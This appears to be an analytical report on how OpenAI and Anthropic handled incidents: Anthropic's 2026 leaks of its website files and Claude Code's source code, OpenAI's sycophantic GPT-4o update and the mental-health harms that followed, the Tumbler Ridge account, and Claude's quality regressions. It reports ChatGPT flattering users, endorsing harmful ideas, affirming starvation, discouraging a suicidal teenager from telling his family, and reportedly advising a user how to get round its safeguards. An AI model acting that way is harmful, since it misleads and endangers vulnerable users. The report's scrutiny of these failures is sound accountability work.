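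Anthropic closed public access the same day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company blamed "human error" in configuring the system and told Fortune that its own AI tools were not involved. Anthropic described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it called a "step change".

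Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI tool for writing software. Companies usually ship such tools in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code.

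A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the file and posted about it on X on 31 March. A post there linking to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Anthropic removed the faulty version and replaced it with a clean one before making any official statement, heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) reported. Most accounts date the release to 31 March, but DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* puts it on 30 March, so the file may have been available for a few hours or for about a day.

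Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or passwords. That is accurate in the sense that nobody broke in, and the leak did not expose the weights of any Claude model either. But Melissa Bischoping of Tanium, a cybersecurity company, told Bloomberg that the code could give attackers a roadmap, including possible ways around the tool's protections. Some developers thought the damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. One, quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that anyone determined could already extract the prompts and the compressed code from the product.

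An ordinary packaging mistake by Anthropic exposed secrets that the company had tried to stop its model from leaking. The leaked code included an "Undercover Mode", which instructs Claude not to mention internal codenames or unreleased versions when it contributes to public software projects.

### The copyright takedowns

Removing the package did not remove the copies of its code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Developers had posted the code there, and thousands of others had copied it. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that pushes websites to remove material quickly when a copyright owner complains, without waiting for a court. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 1 April that GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories, or project folders.

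Some of the targeted repositories contained no leaked code. One belonged to a developer called Theo, who had only proposed an edit to a "skill" (a set of instructions for Claude). Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called this an abuse of the law. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that the overreach "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic then cut the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reposts a PCMag report.

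The likely explanation is how GitHub handles copies, which it calls forks. GitHub generally requires a copyright owner to name each fork, because forks can differ from the original (*A Better DMCA Process*). But it treats large networks of forks differently. In March 2025 Anthropic filed a notice over an earlier leak of Claude Code, listing fewer than 200 forks and stating that all or most of the forks it knew of probably infringed its copyright. GitHub disabled all 438 repositories in the network because of this statement and because the network had more than 100 repositories, according to a note it attached to the notice (GitHub, 2025). In 2026 GitHub again reported acting against an "entire network", so the same rule probably applied.

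If so, Anthropic already had an example of how far such a notice could reach, and either forgot it or didn't check. Threat rigidity could explain why it used the same kind of notice again, but lawyers would probably have sent a takedown request anyway. Anthropic corrected the mistake within a day or two, after developers complained. The takedown failed to contain the leak. Within days a developer had used a rival's AI tool to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reported that this version was still available weeks later.

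### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic's website files | Claude Code's source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who detected it? | Unknown | Outside researchers and Fortune | An outside researcher |
| 2. How long from first internal signal to containment? | Unknown | Same day, counting from Fortune's message | Probably hours |
| 3. Who could stop it, and did they? | Unknown | Anthropic closed access; who decided is unknown | Anthropic withdrew the release; who decided is unknown |
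| 4. When did the lab tell those affected? | Staff by April 2023 | Unknown for the people named in the files | No sign that customers lost data |
| 5. When did it tell the public? | Not before the Times did, in July 2024 | Same day, in reply to Fortune | Same day, after the post on X |
| 6. Did the first account survive? | It gave the public none | Yes, so far | Mostly, but the explanation of the cause changed |
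| 7. What access did outside reviewers get? | No known review | No known review | No known review |
| 8. Did the repair hold? | Unknown | Unknown | A 2025 repair did not |

Most of OpenAI's answers are unknown because it published nothing. An unknown answer should count against a lab that could easily supply it, as OpenAI could have done at any time after the Times published its story.

The most worrying fact for Anthropic is that it learned of both leaks from outsiders. Fortune's reports don't establish how long the website files had been exposed or who else had copied them. An automatic check for public files would have taken little effort.

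Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code leak improved over a day or so. The company first blamed "human error". Lean Blog (2026) argues that companies shouldn't stop there, because the harder questions are why the step was manual and whether the company was releasing software faster than its checks could handle. Cherny partly answered these questions. He wrote that the team had got one of several manual steps wrong, and that such mistakes are the fault of "the process, the culture, or the infra", never of an individual (ITPro, *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*).

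*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Paz told Fortune someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, and that Anthropic denied it. The denial isn't very reassuring, because if everyone followed the normal procedure apart from one slip, the procedure had no check that could catch that slip.

### Forced and voluntary disclosure

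Disclosing an incident tests a lab's candour only when the disclosure is voluntary, meaning the lab could have stayed silent with a good chance that nobody would find out. Disclosure is forced when outsiders already know about the incident or are about to report it.

Fortune already had copies of Anthropic's website files when the company spoke about them, and developers were already examining the Claude Code source in public when it confirmed that leak. Almost any company would have confirmed these leaks, whatever its attitude to openness. Suppose again that half of all labs are sound. If sound and unsound labs are equally certain to admit a leak that everyone can see, the admission leaves the chance that a lab is sound at 50%.

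Forced disclosures can still show whether a lab works quickly and tells the truth about facts that outsiders can check. Anthropic did reasonably well on both. Cherny also volunteered a description of the faulty release process, and his account was more useful than the company's official statement. But as of InfoQ's report in April, Anthropic had not publicly detailed any specific repairs beyond withdrawing the affected versions.

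The draft about Mythos is a harder case, because it contained a warning about the model's danger. Anthropic clearly meant to publish it at some point, since the draft had headings and a publication date, and the company announced the model on 7 April. The public therefore learned of the risk earlier because of the leak, but would probably have learned of it anyway. In its statement to Fortune on 26 March, Anthropic mentioned "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity and a deliberate approach to release, but the warning in the leaked draft was much blunter.

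We learn more from OpenAI's silence in 2023, because the company was free to choose whether to go public. Its executives decided that the public didn't need to know, and they might never have had to defend that decision if two people hadn't been willing to talk to a reporter. But they told the board and the whole staff, and telling the staff was a risk if secrecy was their main aim. So this is evidence that OpenAI would keep a security failure from outsiders when it saw no harm to customers, but much weaker evidence that it would hide one from its own people.

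None of this shows that Anthropic would have behaved better in OpenAI's position. Anthropic has made some voluntary disclosures, such as its report that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. It had investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. But that report was mostly about somebody else's wrongdoing, and it showed Anthropic catching the hackers. A better comparison would be a theft of Anthropic's own secrets that was unknown to outsiders, but the public can't tell whether Anthropic has kept such a theft quiet.

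### Whether the second Anthropic leak was a recurrence

Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026 came from different systems, and the company had only five days to learn from the first. A better website setting would not have prevented the source map from leaking, so the Claude Code leak was not strictly a recurrence of the website leak.

The better comparison is with February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way. Anthropic withdrew that version and had copies taken down. One of its notices from March 2025, published by GitHub (2025), targeted a project whose author stated in its description that the code was extracted from the official Claude Code package. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) counts the 2026 leak as the second in just over a year, while InfoQ says it was reportedly the third error of this kind. None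 of these accounts quotes Anthropic claiming in 2025 that it had fixed the cause, so even this comparison may not strictly show a recurrence. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because Anthropic already knew from the 2025 leak that its packages could expose its source code.

InfoQ lists several simple precautions, such as telling the packaging tool to leave out source maps, or listing the package's contents before publishing. It adds that the software Anthropic used to build Claude Code creates source maps unless someone turns them off. The website system also made files public by default. The two leaks in March had different technical causes, but each happened because the default was unsafe and a person had to remember to change it. An airline in Haunschild and Sullivan's study likewise traced two different mistakes to one cause.

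Cherny's remedy was to "go faster, rather than introducing more process", with more automation and Claude checking the results, according to NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering*. Automation is a sensible fix for a forgotten step because a script checks every release the same way. But if the team was already releasing software too fast to notice unsafe defaults, going faster could cause another leak that the script doesn't check for.

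### Later disclosures

OpenAI's prompt disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 differs from its conduct in 2023, but that attack had an outside victim, which made it much harder to keep secret. The Medicare breach is a closer comparison. OpenAI was slow to report it to the Australian government, but was still more open than in 2023.

Anthropic reacted quickly in March, but its later record is less flattering. On 5 November 2026, a user complained on Claude Code's official GitHub page that the tool had been passing his email address to websites during its searches, and that he now received dozens of fraudulent emails a day. According to Lazzaroni's *Claude Code* (2026), the problem was first reported in April. Anthropic apologised and released an initial protection, but tests published on 9 November raised doubts about whether it worked.

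That same month, security researchers described another leak involving Claude Code. When a developer tells the tool to run a command and not ask again, it saves the command, often including any password in it, to a settings file, which some developers then publish by accident. According to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), the security company GitGuardian found 31,088 different passwords and keys exposed this way, of which 5,343 still worked. Anthropic's documentation advises developers not to share the file, but the tool does not automatically keep it out of the shared project. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, and many of their reports were closed without a fix. Cherny said the team was considering a built-in scan for passwords.

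In March, Anthropic acted within hours when Fortune contacted it or a post spread across X, but ordinary users' reports of later leaks waited for months. This may be partly because the March leaks exposed Anthropic's own secrets, while the later ones exposed its users' data. The number of reports may also have contributed, since NineTwoThree cites an estimate that bots made 49–71% of the 26,792 closures of Claude Code issues. If a bot closes a warning before anyone with authority has read it, the warning doesn't get escalated. A customer who finds a leak in Claude Code therefore can't assume that an unpublicized report will get the response that Fortune got.

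## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the warnings that followed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse harmful ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, published a frank account of how it had overruled its own testers, and promised to block future launches of models that behaved badly. As far as outsiders can tell, it has kept that promise only in part. It responded within days to loud complaints about flattery, but took months to respond to mental health crises among a much smaller number of users.

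### From release to rollback

The first sign of trouble came in March 2025, before the update, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some senior staff to look into it, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

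Meanwhile, engineers preparing the April update built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

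The Times investigation and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) together give the following sequence:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI rolled out HH over a Thursday and Friday. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT saw potential in it.
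- **27 April:** OpenAI decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- **28 April:** It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.
- **29 April:** It published a short explanation.
- **2 May:** It published a much longer one.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT gave them.

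OpenAI responded quickly, within three days, but the rollback only partly solved the problem. It returned users to a version from late March called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. GG was more balanced than HH, but OpenAI did not mention in either of its explanations that GG was sycophantic too.

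### How user feedback changed the model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. The signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total score is

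R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that OpenAI gives it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes reward answers for agreeing with them. The company's early assessment was that this signal, along with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

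An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone proposes a bad business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.54. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55, and the model learns to flatter without being told to.

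### Why favourable results outweighed the testers

OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good test scores or the unease of a few experts. The scores were good partly because no test in its release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model.

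The A/B tests had a different weakness. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model with much the same measure it had just trained the model to improve. A version that had learned to please users was likely to do well. The tests also tracked how often people used ChatGPT, and the Times reports that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company by then.

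The decision to release the update was harder than it looks in hindsight. Vague unease is a poor reason to stop an update if testers find something odd about most of them, and OpenAI did not say how often that happens. But the unease may have been more specific than OpenAI suggested. In its longer explanation, OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers felt the model was "slightly" off. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but OpenAI's explanation probably made the warning sound weaker than it was.

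### What OpenAI promised

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first explanation, "relatively thin". He was delighted by the second, which reminded Willison of a good postmortem for a service outage. In it, OpenAI made these promises:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative.
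- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because keeping it can be expensive. It commits OpenAI to rejecting a model that users like and return to if a few employees object to how it behaves. The promise is also hard to check because outsiders seldom hear about launches that didn't happen. The best evidence that OpenAI is keeping it would be a release that the company delayed because its testers disliked the model's behavior. The Times investigation, published seven months later, does not mention one.

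The promise also applied only to new launches. It did nothing about GG, which hundreds of millions of people were already using.

### Suicides and delusions

During the spring and summer of 2025, some people spent hours a day with ChatGPT and came to harm. The chatbot told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulation, and convinced a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that could break the internet. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

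One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits.

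The April update can't be the main explanation for these cases. HH was the default for only a few days, and Raine's conversations about suicide had started in March. That same month, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman complained to the Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown". The cases also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of its users would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot.

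OpenAI missed the scale of the problem because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. It had reasons to look for them. In 2020, when the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to create AI companions, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about suicide and eating disorders. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A study by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

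The repairs took most of the year. After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. It also introduced parental alerts and reminders to take a break, and began searching for conversations about self-harm. Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 and found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI told the Times that it had since improved this.

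GPT-5 is the best evidence that OpenAI took the promise seriously, because it was safer but less popular. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after these complaints it restored the old model for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. There was a case for this, since removing a chatbot overnight can distress the people most attached to it. But OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

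So within six months of the rollback, managers were again under pressure to judge the model by how often people came back to it. None of this breaks the promise as OpenAI worded it, and a friendly chatbot doesn't have to be sycophantic.

In court, OpenAI has mostly denied responsibility. In its answer to the Raine suit, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In June 2026, when PBS reported that several states were investigating possible harm to users, OpenAI similarly said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people in recent cases to seek support. Florida had sued the company earlier that month, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning of the dangers. By early September, Bond (2026) had counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings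 and other harms involving chatbot users in an NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Most of the suits concerned ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs' claims remain allegations.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, about a month after OpenAI promised to take its testers' unease more seriously, a different group of staff warned its leaders about a user. An automated system had flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees debated the case. Some thought she might be violent in real life and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI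 banned the account. The company later confirmed these events, according to Mother Jones (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI's rule was to contact police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Imminence is the harder requirement to meet, because it covers someone who threatens to attack a school tomorrow but not someone who may do so in eight months. OpenAI's leaders may have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was the problem. OpenAI did have reasons for a strict rule. The Journal reported that it weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

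Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the shooting. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily taken guns away. But they didn't know what she had written to ChatGPT, and knowing might have changed how they dealt with her.

The disagreement inside OpenAI went beyond this case. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to police, and some staff pushed for more while its lawyers argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a later Journal report. Even 30 referrals a year is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

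### What changed after the shooting

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). But OpenAI did not mention the shooter's account when it met provincial officials the day after the shooting, according to *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history*, an article in the partisan outlet The Post Millennial that cites a statement from the province. The public learned of the account from the Journal. Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, 72 days after the shooting (The Next Web, 2026).

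On 26 February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain what the company was changing. O'Leary (2026) said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases, and that the criteria had become more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date. She said OpenAI would also establish direct contacts with Canadian police and try harder to catch banned users who open new accounts. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after being banned, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public.

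O'Leary added that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have used them to review accounts it had banned but not reported. O'Leary didn't mention doing so. A lab that changes a safety rule because it was too strict should presumably recheck the cases the old rule excluded.

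By April OpenAI had published a fuller description of the process. Trained reviewers assess what the automated systems flag and refer the most serious cases for deeper investigation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible" but applies them more flexibly. The post gives no figures for how many more cases now reach the police, so it is unclear from it how much has changed in practice.

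### What the lawsuits allege

Families, survivors, the school district and the British Columbia government have brought 41 lawsuits in California. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). This is consistent with the Journal's account but more specific than what OpenAI has confirmed.

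The most serious allegation, made in thirty complaints filed in September, is that the decision to overrule them came from Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, and that Altman ratified it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. In a statement to Bond, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the internal messages.

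Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards and had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If this is true, OpenAI's failure included the model's bad behaviour as well as the decision about the police.

Some of this should soon be easier to check. OpenAI wanted to keep the chat logs sealed, but on 3 December a federal judge ruled that it had not shown compelling reasons to do so. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the court will release most of them on 8 December, leaving out those about weapons and explosives. The logs should show how ChatGPT behaved, but not how OpenAI's leaders reached their decision.

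OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier has accused the company of abandoning mediation. Almost any company facing 41 lawsuits would defend itself, and denying a legal duty doesn't contradict Altman's apology. OpenAI's dispute with the province's privacy commissioner is more revealing. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and the company went to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but it is resisting the kind of outside review that could establish who made which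 decisions.

### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | GPT-4o update | Suicides and delusions | Tumbler Ridge account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who detected it? | Expert testers, then users | Mostly users and families | OpenAI's automated system |
| 2. How long from first internal signal to containment? | Three days from full release to rollback; testers had doubts earlier | About five months, from the March emails to GPT-5 | OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but missed the second one |
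| 3. Who could stop it, and did they? | OpenAI released it despite the doubts, then withdrew it | OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August | Leaders chose not to call the police |
| 4. When did the lab tell those affected? | Within days | Unknown | It told the police after the shooting |
| 5. When did it tell the public? | 29 April 2025 | It admitted weak safeguards after the Raine suit | When the Journal reported it |
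| 6. Did the first account survive? | Mostly, but it played down the testers' warning | Unclear | Yes on the ban; who made the decision is in dispute |
| 7. What access did outside reviewers get? | No known review | Researchers tested GPT-5 | OpenAI is contesting a regulator's order |
| 8. Did the repair hold? | Partly | Partly | Unknown |

In the first and third cases, employees noticed a problem and felt able to raise it, which is what Edmondson would hope to find in a well-run hospital unit. Their warnings reached people who could act on them. The leaders then put a formal standard (test scores in the first case, a referral threshold in the third) above the judgement of staff who had looked closely at the evidence. OpenAI changed its launch reviews after the first case and its referral criteria after the third. As at the airline in Haunschild and Sullivan's study, the two failures may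 share a cause, which is how OpenAI's leaders treat warnings that staff can't put into numbers. Neither change addressed that cause outside its own area.

These two cases may give a misleading picture of OpenAI's judgement, because the public hears about overruled warnings only when things end badly. If OpenAI's staff raised hundreds of alarms in 2025 and its leaders were wrong about two, its judgement would look much better than it does here. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many police referrals its reviewers recommend each year and how many its leaders reject. O'Leary promised in the letter that OpenAI would work on transparency about its reports to police, but a count of those reports would leave out cases like Van Rootselaar's, which it didn't report.

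## Anthropic's two periods of degraded Claude quality

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, customers complained that Claude had become worse. Both times Anthropic eventually agreed and published a detailed postmortem. Both periods involved regressions, changes that make a released model behave worse, so the second is a test of whether the repairs promised after the first worked. Anthropic seems to have fixed the bugs of 2025, but by the following spring it had mostly failed to keep its broader promise to notice bad answers sooner.

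### The bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. One, starting on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer documents. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

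On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or made obvious errors in code.

The remaining bug affected how Claude chose words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software found these with an approximate method that sometimes dropped the top one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the fix was only partial. Anthropic published no figures for the share of requests affected by this bug or by the misconfigured servers.

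Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its overall scores barely changed. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations where things had gone wrong. And the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change.

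Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic started investigating only late in the month, because it found the early ones hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. This excuse is partly fair, since Willison (2025) noted on 30 August that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He was quoting Anthropic's first admission, that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic did not notify users of Sonnet 4 until 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began, in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page. There it said that the problem had affected "a small percentage" of requests, with an increase from 29 August. It published the figures of 16% and 30% eight days later, in the postmortem.

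Engineers elsewhere mostly admired the postmortem. Clive Chan of OpenAI praised it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). But Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, saw no sign of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). He thought Anthropic was simply planning to rely more on evaluations of Claude's answers, even though those evaluations had just failed.

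### The changes of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not the cause.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It told users about the change in a pop-up. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and said it had reversed it on 7 April. But VentureBeat found that the public list of changes for that day mentions business customers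 and people who pay for direct access to the models, but not individual subscribers, so the ordinary users who complained most may have waited longer.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can check why it made each edit. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude carried on with less and less record of what it had been trying to do. The bug also made Anthropic's servers process the same text repeatedly, which probably used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic announced tighter limits at peak hours on the same day, so customers who ran out early knew about the new limits but not the bug. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

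On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new line in Claude Code's system prompt instructing Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

### What Anthropic told users who complained

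On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, posted on GitHub an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude was reading less of the surrounding code before making changes, giving up early more often and needing more correction. She concluded that nobody could trust it with complex engineering.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April and copied his answer into *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of her complaint. He thanked her for her care but disputed her main conclusion. He wrote that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, so Claude could appear in her logs to be thinking less than it was. He called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and explained how to turn it up. He answered "This is false" to a claim on X that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code.

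Cherny was right that the company had disclosed the lower setting and that hidden reasoning could distort an analysis like Laurenzo's. Other evidence that Claude had gotten worse was weaker still. In one widely shared test, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.3%, but VentureBeat reported that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

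Even if Laurenzo was wrong about the cause, she may have been right that something was broken. InfoQ (2026) found that the symptoms she described closely match those in the postmortem. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had been live for 11 days when Cherny answered her.

Anthropic's later replies are harder to defend. On 11 April, the day after Anthropic fixed that bug, its engineer Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had declined to answer Fortune's specific questions on the record. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had answered a question about the complaints by pointing to a 6 March post on how to change the effort setting. By then engineers knew of a much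 more serious fault. They may have wanted to finish investigating before explaining it, but they could have said they had found a bug.

Anthropic published its postmortem on 23 April and reset usage limits for all subscribers, but announced no refunds. The reset helped customers whose allowance the bug had used up, but not those who had already cancelled. Anthropic offered no compensation in its 2025 postmortem.

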